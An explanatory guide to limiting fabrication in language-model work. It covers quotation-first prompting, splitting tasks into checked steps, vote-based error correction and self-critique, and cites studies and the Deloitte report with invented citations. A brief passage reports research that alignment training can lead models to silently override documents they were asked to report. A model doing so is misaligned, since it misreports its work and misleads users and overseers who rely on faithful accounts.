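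The type of flaw made a large difference. Models handled missing information fairly well and did worst when the text had the wrong level of detail, as when a question asks for a city's average income and the text gives two people's salaries. Quoting first doesn't solve this, because both salaries are relevant and the model would quote them instead of answering "No relevant quotes found". Similarly, a text that contradicts itself provides two relevant quotes that disagree. It makes sense to add a line such as "If the quotes conflict, or don't answer the question at the level of detail I asked for, say so and don't estimate."

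A source that doesn't mention something is also easy to confuse with one that rules it out. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, ran three prompts, one of which asked for quotations first, on the same hospital discharge summaries. Most of the prompts' disagreements on yes-or-no items were over this distinction. Requiring a quotation for "no" as well as "yes" should help separate the two cases. Murin measured only how often the prompts agreed, so the study doesn't show which prompt was most accurate.

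### What quoting can't fix

A faithful quotation from a wrong document passes every check described so far. Zhang, Chen and colleagues note that a guideline may be out of date, which would make a fully supported claim inaccurate. Asking the model to put the document's date beside each quotation gives the reader a chance to notice. The error can also come from the model rather than the document. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) argues that alignment training, which developers use to make models behave well, can cause them to override a document they were told to report, without saying so. A quotation beside the claim makes such a change easier to spot.

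With a large collection of documents, a search step usually picks a few sections for the model to read, and the model can quote only from those. In the clinical study, keyword search returned the section each question was based on among its top five results for 72.5% of questions. When a language model instead chose about four sections per question from short summaries, that figure rose to 91.9%. The true figures may be higher, since another section could sometimes answer the question equally well. When the model finds nothing to quote, its message should therefore read "No relevant quotes found in the sections supplied", so that readers don't think the whole collection was checked.

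The order of search results can affect how often a model makes unsupported claims. *Financial Evidence Crowding* (2026) changed only the order of the retrieved evidence, keeping the model and prompt the same. The share of responses with unsupported claims fell by 8.3 percentage points on one set of financial questions and by 2.2 on another.

Some correct conclusions follow from several passages but aren't stated in any one of them. If another clause of the lease sets the break date at 30 June 2027, the tenant must give notice by the end of December 2026, but no passage states that deadline. A strict rule that removes every claim without a supporting quotation would delete the most useful line in the answer. The prompt can allow such conclusions if they cite every quotation they depend on and carry a label such as "worked out from quotes 1 and 4", so that a person can check the reasoning.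 Models are worse at this than at quoting support for a simple fact. Buchmann and colleagues found that well-supported answers were more likely to be right when the answer was a single fact, but not when it combined several, because the models had trouble supplying evidence for complex claims.

Omissions are the hardest to detect, because there is no false statement to check. The lease might say elsewhere that a break notice is invalid if any rent is overdue. An answer that leaves this out could contain only exact quotations and well-supported claims, and still cost the tenant another year's rent. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for research papers that replies only with passages copied from them, which rules out invented text. The best language model tested scored 48.7 out of 100 for picking the same words as human annotators, and a small model trained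 for the task scored 53.6. The score drops for irrelevant words as well as missing ones, and the annotators' choices were partly subjective, but such a system can't guarantee that it has found everything. Asking in a separate request for every condition, exception and definition that affects the lease's break clause would give the model a second chance to find the line about overdue rent.

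## Splitting a task into steps with checkpoints

Asking separately for the exceptions to a break clause is a small example of *task decomposition*, which means splitting a request into smaller steps, each with its own prompt and output. Longer jobs also benefit from *checkpoints* between steps, where a person, a program or a model must accept the output before work continues. At a checkpoint, a reviewer can delete an invented study before any conclusions depend on it. A reviewer who finds the study only in the finished summary has to work out which conclusions relied on it.

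In 2022, Zhou and colleagues introduced least-to-most prompting, in which a model breaks a hard problem into simpler ones and solves them in order. The same year, Press and colleagues introduced self-ask, in which the model writes and answers its own follow-up questions before answering the main one. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such methods, notes that a web search can check each self-ask answer separately. It also warns that errors can pass from earlier steps to later ones.

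Both methods let the model choose the steps, so it may skip a necessary one or add a pointless one. When the procedure is known, a person can write the steps instead. Yang and colleagues expect this to make results vary less. It also lets the designer add checks for weaknesses the model might overlook.

### A literature summary in four steps

Suppose a school board member asks a model with web search to summarize the research on whether later start times help teenagers sleep. Given a single request, the model would search, read, compare and write without stopping, and an invented study would look the same in the summary as a real one. The following procedure splits the work into steps.

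1. List the facts the task needs. Here, each study needs a title, authors, a year and a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). The summary also needs the number of students, how much later school started, how much longer the students slept, and how the researchers measured sleep.
2. Make each step's output small enough to check. A table row with one figure and one quotation takes a minute or so, while a page of finished prose can take an hour.
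3. At each checkpoint, accept, correct or delete every item. Start the next step in a new conversation that contains only the accepted items, so that a deleted study can't come back.
4. If there isn't time to check everything, check the steps where an error would spread furthest.

| Step | Instruction to the model | What a person checks |
|---|---|---|
| Find sources | "List up to 12 studies, with title, authors, year, DOI and the link where you found each one. If you find fewer, list fewer." | Are the studies on the topic? Is a well-known one missing? |
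| Confirm they exist | "Look up each DOI. Copy the title, authors and year from the record, or write NOT FOUND." | Does each record match the list? Open every mismatch by hand. |
| Extract findings | "Fill in one row per study from the attached text. Give a quotation for each figure, or null if the text has none." | Is the quotation in the paper, and does it support the figure? |
| Write | "Summarize these rows in 400 words. Cite a row for every claim and add no other facts." | Do the numbers and comparisons match the rows? Does the summary claim more than they do? |

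Suppose the search produces 12 studies. Two have no record, and the DOI of another leads to a different paper. The checker deletes the two and corrects the DOI. One of the remaining ten measured only attendance, so nine studies reach the writing step, with an average of 30 extra minutes of sleep. If the checker had missed one deleted study that claimed 90 minutes, the average would have risen to 36, and the finished text would not have shown why.

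A program can do most of the checking that the listed studies exist, since it only has to compare the list with publishers' records. The model shouldn't do this from memory, because a model that has just invented a study may also confirm that the study exists.

*Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes CoSLR, a literature-review system with a similar layout. A researcher must approve the search strategy, choose the papers and approve the final report. The researcher also uploads each chosen paper as a PDF, which is a safeguard against invented papers because nobody can upload one. However, CoSLR has no mandatory checkpoint between extracting the findings and writing the report, so a misread figure could reach the draft before anyone had to look at it.

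### How errors add up

If each of 20 steps is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Now suppose a checkpoint after each step catches and repairs four errors in five. The reliability of each step rises to:

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99

The chance that the whole task succeeds is then 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. For n steps with reliability p, and checkpoints that repair a share c of the errors, the formula is:

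chance that every step is right = (p + (1 − p) × c)ⁿ

| Share of errors repaired | Reliability of each step | All 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| One in three | 96.7% | 51% |
| Half | 97.5% | 60% |
| Four in five | 99% | 82% |
| 19 in 20 | 99.75% | 95% |

Checkpoints that repair four in five errors would raise the success rate of the four-step literature summary from 81% to 96%. Short tasks fail less often to begin with, but checking still removes most of their failures.

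The calculation assumes that a checkpoint never spoils a correct output. Such errors can undo much of the benefit. If the checker turned 1% of correct outputs into wrong ones, each step's reliability would fall from 99% to about 98%, and the chance of getting all 20 steps right would fall from 82% to 67%.

Assuming that errors are independent is also a strong assumption. If every error fell in the same 5% of tasks, 95% of tasks would succeed without any checkpoints. Real errors usually cluster to some degree, since one badly scanned paper can cause errors in several steps. Clustering becomes a problem when the checker tends to miss the same errors the model makes, because it will then catch a smaller share of errors than c.

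Splitting a task into steps helps only if the product of the steps' success rates exceeds the success rate of the undivided task, according to Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025) in *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*. If a model gets the undivided task right 60% of the time, four equally reliable steps must each succeed more than 88% of the time. Hsiao and colleagues expect smaller steps to be more reliable because each gives the model less irrelevant material to process.

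They tested this on four kinds of task, including planning travel and stacking blocks. A person wrote the breakdown, and a model checked each step before the next one began. Without the breakdown, the open model GPT-oss-120b never booked even the first flight correctly in 43 travel requests. With it, the model booked the first flight correctly in 81% of the requests, but errors still accumulated over later steps. It booked both flights correctly in 60% of the requests, and both flights and the hotel in 40%.

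The comparison probably overstates the method's benefit, because on the undivided task the model often kept rereading the same two files until it ran out of attempts. Hsiao and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write breakdowns for two of the tasks. These worked better than no breakdown, but results were mixed compared with the human-written ones. The experiments measured task success and didn't count fabrications separately.

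### Where to put the checkpoints

The formula treats all steps alike, so five checkpoints among 20 steps would raise the chance of success from 36% to 44% wherever they were placed. In real workflows, position matters. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much by damaging steps on purpose.

Researchers used a model to plan more than 100 workflows for mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks. They then damaged one step at a time by changing its instructions, removing its input from earlier steps, or replacing its output with a faulty one. After each change, they reran the later steps and measured how much the accuracy of the final result fell.

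Damage to the last step did the most harm, followed by damage to the first. Errors in the middle steps mattered less because later steps could often correct them. Steps that combined many inputs were more vulnerable than those with few, but the number of later steps that used an output made almost no difference. Ro and colleagues therefore check the last step first, then the first step, then the middle steps in order of how many inputs they combine.

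Their full system also chooses a type of check for each step, and it raised accuracy by 18.3% on average compared with no checking. All the checks use language models, and in the worst cases, checking a single output cost 53.2 times as much as producing it, or took 28.9 times as long. More expensive checks weren't always better, and some checks lowered accuracy. To save time, the system starts the next step while the check is still running, and redoes that work if the check changes the output substantially. This cut the time to a fully checked result by up to 48.7%.

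The ranking needs some adjustment for fabricated answers. A mistake in the middle of a coding task often leaves signs that a later step can respond to, such as a crash, but an invented study leaves none, so nothing prompts the writing step to remove it. Someone with time for only two checks on the literature summary should probably confirm that the sources exist and compare the final draft with the extracted rows. The draft ranks high both because it is the last step and because it combines the most inputs.

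### A million steps without an error

When each step has one clearly right answer, splitting can go much further. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves, but failed almost every time with more.

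The method works as follows:

1. Ask for a single move in each request. The prompt contains the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, and sees nothing else of the game.
2. Discard any response that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and ask again. Don't try to repair it.
3. Repeat the same request until one answer has k more votes than any other.
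4. Use the winning position in the next request.

Suppose the model is right with probability p, and all its wrong votes go to the same rival answer, which is the worst case. The vote then picks the right move with probability:

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

For a task with s steps, the chance that every vote picks the right answer is:

(1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

With k = 1, the first valid answer wins and the formula reduces to pˢ, the same calculation as for 20 steps without checkpoints.

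| Lead needed (k) | 20 steps, model right 95% of the time | 1,048,575 steps, model right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | practically 0% |
| 2 | 95% | 35% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 99.9% |

To find the lead needed for a target probability t, solve the formula for k and round up:

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p) / p)

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a lead of three votes can be enough for both a short task and a very long one. The number of requests is roughly s × k / (2p − 1), so the 20-step task with k = 3 would take about 67 requests, compared with 20 for a single pass. Voting on larger steps would take far more requests, because two long answers rarely match exactly.

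Meyerson and colleagues first estimated error rates on a sample of moves. They chose GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, mainly because it had the lowest projected cost of the commercial models they compared. With k = 3, it made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

Discarding long or badly formatted responses helped because they were often wrong. Short responses had an error rate of around one in 1,000, but beyond about 700 tokens this rose to roughly one in ten. Such responses were rare, so removing them barely changed the average error rate. It also reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which mattered more.

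Most moves needed only three votes, but one needed 18. Some responses had read a list of disks backwards and mistaken disk 14, at the bottom of a stack, for the top one. Two responses chose the same illegal move but recorded different positions afterwards, so their votes counted towards different answers. The right answer eventually won, but with worse luck, a mistake on one move could have ruined the whole run.

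### When votes agree on an invention

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. The current position and the previous move are all the model needs to choose the next one, so splitting the task loses no context. Each move also has one right answer, which a program can recognize and count. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary code could solve the puzzle, and chose it because it tests reliability over a very long task.

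A literature summary has few of these features. Two good summaries won't match word for word, and there is no single correct list of sources. Some of the extraction work does have these features, such as copying the number of students in a study, because the answer is short and can be checked against the paper.

Voting also requires the model to give the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. Suppose that, when asked who wrote an obscure paper, it names the right author 40% of the time and the same wrong author 60% of the time. With k = 3, the vote picks the right author only 23% of the time. With k = 10, this falls to 2%. Requiring more votes then makes the result less accurate while making it look more certain. Yang and colleagues make the same point about majority voting, which assumes that the most frequent answer is correct.

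If the model invents something different each time, the voting may never produce a clear leader. A program can stop after, say, ten votes and return "not established" if no answer is clearly ahead. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes to make repeated mistakes less likely, but they didn't need to try it.

### What splitting can cost

A step that receives only its own input may lack something the user said at the start. The board member asked about teenagers, but if the extraction prompt leaves that out, the step might report the average for a whole school district, including eight-year-olds. Lost context accounted for about 19% of the failures that Ro and colleagues modeled, based on the failure records they used to design their experiment. The remedy is to include the original request and the list of needed facts in every prompt, but not the entire history,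 which would bring back the clutter that splitting was meant to remove.

The model can also treat an error from an early step as fact in later ones. A prompt that begins "Here are the ten studies on start times" implies that all ten exist and are relevant, even if nobody has checked. Each item should have a status label, such as "record found" or "not confirmed", until someone accepts or deletes it.

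A model may also invent content when a step has too little information to work with. If a paper is behind a paywall and the extraction step receives only its title, the model may fill in the findings from memory. Hsiao and colleagues saw something similar in a task that required looking up recipes in a database. When the task wasn't split into steps, GPT-oss-120b often seemed to skip the database and answer directly, and it was wrong every time. Each step should therefore let the model say that it lacks the information it needs. A program should also stop the work when a step has nothing to pass on, because a model asked to summarize rows may invent them if there are none.

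The extra requests added little to the total time in the experiments by Hsiao and colleagues. Each cycle usually took longer with a breakdown, but the model needed fewer cycles on most tasks. Human checking often adds more time. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports a simulation in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. C4TBH, a Dartmouth research center, describes a study that used 146,000 real messages and found that physicians could take longer to edit AI-drafted replies to patients than to write the replies themselves. If checking a step takes longer than doing it, a person should do that step.

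### A review that failed

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system behind its welfare compliance rules. Newsday (2025) puts the contract at 440,000 Australian dollars. Deloitte delivered the final report in July 2025, and Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, later noticed that it cited works that didn't exist.

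Correspondence that the department released under freedom of information law (DEWR, 2025) shows that the report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five different pages. Crawford confirmed that neither book existed, although she had written blog posts with similar titles. The report also gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney and, according to a journalist's inquiry, used it to support a position at odds with its argument. Paoli (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the report also contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

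The department had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to help analyze computer code. Deloitte had also used it to summarize a court case and for "completing and formatting citations", and confirmed that the tools had probably contributed to the errors. Completing a citation means filling in missing details, so a model is likely to invent something at that step. It also looks like clerical work, which may be why nobody checked it properly.

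The department asked Deloitte to repay the final installment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte (2025) apologized and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It maintained that the report's findings and recommendations were unaffected.

A library search would have shown within minutes that the Crawford books don't exist. Carney's article is real, so someone would have had to compare it with the claim to catch its misuse. The literature summary therefore has one checkpoint for whether sources exist and another for what they found.

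### How often reviewers accept wrong output

Deloitte's review process broke down, but reviewers who do check AI output also miss many errors. In an April 2025 study, Biro and colleagues asked primary care physicians to review AI-drafted replies to patients, some containing errors. The physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of them considered the drafts safe, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that they missed two thirds of the faulty messages on average. A checkpoint that catches one error in three would raise the chance of completing 20 steps correctly from 36% to 51%, compared with 82% in the earlier example.

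Expertise helps but doesn't solve the problem. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the following results.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
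|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI system was simulated and its error rate was high, so these figures don't carry over directly to everyday practice.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a similar effect in the general public. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning questions, some with access to a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give right or wrong answers. PsyPost reports that in the first experiment, people working alone got about 46% right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71% right when its answers were correct and 31% when they were wrong. Once people had opened the chat, they followed about 80% of its wrong answers. Using the chatbot also made them more confident, even when it was wrong. Paying people for correct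 answers and telling them after each question whether they were right reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

Human review can do much better. *For the record* cites a case in which it cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The difference may be partly because misheard words often look odd on the page, unlike fluent fabrications. The paper also reports that human reviewers still have trouble spotting omissions.

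### Making human checks work

Users can approve a step without checking it. Islam and colleagues surveyed 63 people who had used CoSLR, which has mandatory checkpoints, for about 15 minutes, and 35% rated their trust in unchecked AI summaries at 4 or 5 out of 5. The survey measured attitudes and didn't record whether people skipped the checks, but it suggests that checkpoints alone don't make users careful.

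One remedy is for reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance on AI. For the school summary, the checker could pick three studies at random, find the change in sleep in each paper, and write it down before opening the model's table. Islam and colleagues note that people tend to like such systems less, so it may be more practical to do this for a sample than for every row.

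Showing the reviewer the model's explanation is less dependable. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they help when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. A reviewer can easily check a quotation with a page number, but the model's argument that the figure is reliable may persuade them without giving them anything to look up.

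Reviewers also need a realistic idea of how often the model is wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers, apparently AI models, reviewed drafts of which 30% were faulty. When told that only 3% were faulty, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. When told the true rate, they looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client. The experiment needs repeating with people, but it is a good reason not to tell reviewers that a tool is "almost always right".

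The checker should also be able to answer "could not confirm". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. If a form offers only "accept" and "reject", the checker has no way to express uncertainty, much like a model that isn't given the option to say it doesn't know.

Over-reliance seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A hospital's catch rate is therefore a poor guide to a school board's, and it is better for each organization to measure its own. Someone other than the checker can change ten figures in the extracted rows, keep a list of the changes, and count how many the checker finds. If the checker finds four, the catch rate c is about 0.4, and the chance of getting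 all 20 steps right when each is 95% reliable is about 54%.

Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate, and *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can make detection look better than it is. In its experiment, reviewers caught 89% of errors that used another company's figure, which left a visible duplicate, but only 44% to 67% of other kinds. The planted errors should therefore resemble the model's real mistakes, and whoever planted them must restore the original figures before the rows go to the writing step.

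## Asking the model to review its own answer

*Self-critique* means asking a model to review its answer, and usually revise it, without giving it any new information. It is appealing because human reviewers are slow and miss many errors, and it takes only an extra request or two. However, the review can change a right answer to a wrong one as well as correct a wrong one.

### Ways to ask for a review

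| Form | Typical wording | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing doubt | "Are you sure?" | It names no fault, so the model may repeat its answer or change it for no good reason. |
| Reviewer with a list of faults | "Act as a fact-checker. Look for wrong dates, unsupported claims and missing exceptions." | The model may report faults because the prompt asked for some. |
| Least certain claims | "List the three claims you are least sure of, and explain why." | A fabrication the model states confidently won't be on the list. |
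| Repeated critique and revision | "Criticize this draft, then rewrite it to fix the problems." | Each round is another chance to spoil something that was right. |

TechRadar's *Ask ChatGPT 'What are you unsure about?'*, from September 2026, recommends a version of the third form. The question often led ChatGPT to point out an assumption it had made earlier, and the writer could then supply the missing fact. The evidence is one person's experience, without measurements. The technique works partly because the user adds information, which a model reviewing alone can't do.

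*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known version of repeated critique. The model writes a draft, gives feedback on it, and rewrites it with all the earlier drafts and feedback in view. It repeats this until it finds nothing more to fix, or for up to four rounds. The feedback has to be specific, pointing to particular words and proposing a change. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

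For the lease example, a review prompt could read:

> Below are a lease, a question and a draft answer. The draft may contain several errors or none. Check it against the lease for these faults:
>
> 1. a figure, date or name that differs from the lease
> 2. a claim that the lease doesn't support
> 3. a condition or exception that changes the answer but is missing from it
> 4. a calculation that doesn't follow from its inputs
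>
> For each fault, copy the exact words from the draft, explain what is wrong, and quote the clause that shows it. For a missing condition, quote the clause and name the sentence it affects. If the lease doesn't settle a point, write CANNOT CONFIRM and don't suggest a replacement. If you find no faults, write NO ERROR FOUND. Don't rewrite the draft.

"Several errors or none" and NO ERROR FOUND let the model complete the task without inventing a fault. Asking for the exact words and the clause lets a person check each reported fault in a few seconds. The last line keeps the original answer intact until someone has made those checks. An answer from memory has no clause to quote, so the prompt should instead ask how a person could check each doubtful claim. Nobody has tested this exact prompt, but the evidence below suggests it will work much better with the lease attached.

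### Noticing, locating and correcting an error

Suppose the draft says the tenant must wait 14 days for the deposit, but the correct figure is 28. The model has to notice that the draft contains an error, locate it, and correct it. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured these three abilities separately and found that a model can be good at one and poor at another.

Three older models each attempted 500 of the harder problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Li then gave each model its own wrong solutions. In one version, Li asked the model whether the solution was correct, and in another, Li asked it to check each step and fix any errors. In a third version, the model first guessed which step was wrong and received that guess as a hint.

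| Model | Accuracy | Wrong solutions | Noticed the error | Corrected it | Corrected it with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |

GPT-3.5 detected most of its errors but corrected only about a quarter of them. Claude corrected nearly three times as many errors as it detected, probably because checking each step led it to solve the problem again, which can correct an error without the model detecting it.

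The test for noticing errors included only wrong solutions, so a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100%. Some of GPT-3.5's 81.5% may therefore reflect a general tendency to call solutions wrong. A useful reviewer must also accept correct ones, which Li didn't measure.

The hints roughly halved the corrections by GPT-3.5 and Claude. Li writes that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from five to eight out of 30, which is too few to mean much either way. A wrong guess about the location may direct the model to a step that was correct, which is another reason for a person to check the reported location before the model rewrites anything.

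### The balance of repaired and spoiled answers

Whether a review helps overall depends on how many right answers it spoils and how many wrong ones it repairs. Let a be the accuracy before the review, h the share of right answers that the review spoils, and r the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Then:

accuracy after review = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and the review spoils 5% of the right answers and repairs 15% of the wrong ones. It spoils 4 answers and repairs 3, so accuracy falls:

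0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.79

If the review repairs 30% of the wrong answers, it fixes 6, and accuracy rises to 82%.

The review raises accuracy only if (1 − a)r > ah, so r must be more than a / (1 − a) times h. That ratio rises steeply as the model becomes more accurate, because there are more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair. The table shows the repair rate needed to break even when the review spoils 5% of right answers.

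| Accuracy before review | Wrong answers the review must repair |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |

Above about 95.2%, accuracy would fall even if the review repaired every error.

The same formula applies to Li's results. GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors, so the review would raise its accuracy as long as the model changed less than about 14% of its right answers to wrong ones. For DeepSeek, the limit would be about 1%.

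DeepSeek, the most accurate of the three models, corrected the smallest share of its errors, which Li calls the accuracy-correction paradox. Li's proposed explanation, the error depth hypothesis, is that better models make fewer errors but ones that are harder to repair. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's, and most of DeepSeek's other errors came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly about it. However, these figures rely on the models' classifications of their own errors. DeepSeek also made only 30 errors, so its true repair rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the rates of both weaker models. The paradox could therefore be due to chance, and the hypothesis is only a reasonable guess so far. The effect of starting accuracy follows from the formula alone, so it doesn't depend on the paradox or the hypothesis.

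### The dispute over early results

Madaan and colleagues tested their method on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. GPT-4's score for conversational replies rose from 25.4 to 74.6. Most scores measured which version people or another model preferred, or whether the text met certain requirements. A more engaging reply can score well on preference even if some details are false.

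Mathematics was the exception. Scores for all three models rose by 0.2 points or less because the feedback rarely identified a mistake. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. The gain rose to more than 5 points when an outside source identified wrong answers.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested self-review on questions with definite answers. The model answered, looked for problems with its answer, and answered again.

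| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |

The prompt, which told the model to "find problems with your answer", probably caused much of the collapse in the last row. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, so a model told to look for faults can easily switch to one of them. More neutral prompts did less damage but didn't improve accuracy. With three of these, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy in mathematics fell from 91.5% to between 88% and 91% after one review.

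Earlier studies had reported gains on the same tests, but they used the answer key to decide when to stop the review. The model never reviewed a correct first answer, so h in the formula was zero. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7% under those conditions, which users can't reproduce unless they already know the answers.

Huang and colleagues found a different problem in one of the *Self-Refine* tasks, which asked for text containing 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't clearly say that the text must include all of them, while the feedback prompt asked which were missing. *Self-Refine* reported that review raised coverage of the words from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues added the requirement to the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% without review and fell to 75.1% with it. The original request should therefore include anything the reviewer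 is supposed to look for.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the research up to May 2024. They found no convincing case of a model improving its best first answer in general tasks through prompted self-feedback alone. Models could usually revise well when the feedback was reliable, so the difficulty lay in producing that feedback. Kamoi and colleagues identified three situations in which reviews do work:

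- Checking is much easier than answering. For example, if the answer is a list of politicians born in New York, the model can check one name at a time.
- Something outside the model provides reliable feedback, such as a program that runs the model's code and reports errors.
- Developers have trained the model to review, often with more than 100,000 examples.

### Reasoning tasks in 2026

More recent results fit this pattern and show clearer gains. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on logic puzzles, hard reasoning tasks, expert questions and word games. In the logic puzzles, known as SAT problems, the model must set variables to true or false so that a formula holds. Solutions can be very hard to find but are easy to check. The table shows accuracy before and after the review.

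| Model | SAT puzzles | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 27.8% → 26.5% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 35.0% → 34.5% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 39.0% → 42.8% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 42.0% → 47.8% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 84.0% → 85.1% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

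BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The Gemini Pro row uses version 3 for the first two columns and version 2.5 for the last.

On average, the reviews removed about two thirds of the errors on the SAT puzzles and changed very few right answers to wrong ones. Gains on the other two tests were much smaller, and some of the differences could easily be due to chance. Within BBEH, reviews helped most on tasks that two other models had rated as easy to verify or as requiring a lot of reasoning. They helped little or not at all on tasks that were neither, such as recommending films.

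The gains on Humanity's Last Exam may not carry over to tasks where the model is usually right. When DeepSeek reviewed its answers, it changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 17% of its wrong ones. Accuracy still rose because only 13.5% of its initial answers were right. At the same rates, a model that started at 80% accuracy would fall to about 33%.

Claude Haiku's score dropped when it was asked to review its answers in Codenames, a word game where the model gives a one-word clue to a set of target words. It replaced its original clue in about 99% of turns. A model that changes nearly every answer is probably treating the review as an instruction to change, so the prompt needs rewording. Stav and colleagues didn't compare reviews with other uses of the extra computing time, such as a longer first attempt.

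Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found more mixed results across 29 open models and three tests. Self-review lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause (judging whether a causal claim follows from given correlations). Four of the results show the effect of starting accuracy.

| Model and test | Accuracy before review | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy (points) |
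|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | +6.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 1.4% | 20.7% | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | −1.1 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their errors. The smaller model changed correct answers to wrong ones far more often, yet its accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points while the larger model's fell. The smaller model's starting accuracy of 17.4% is suspiciously low for school mathematics, so the second prompt may have partly made up for a poor first one.

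Zhang also gave 11 models five review prompts for the same BoolQ answers. Average accuracy fell with all five, but least with the neutral prompt. Prompts that pushed the model to change its answer made more right answers wrong without correcting enough extra wrong ones to compensate.

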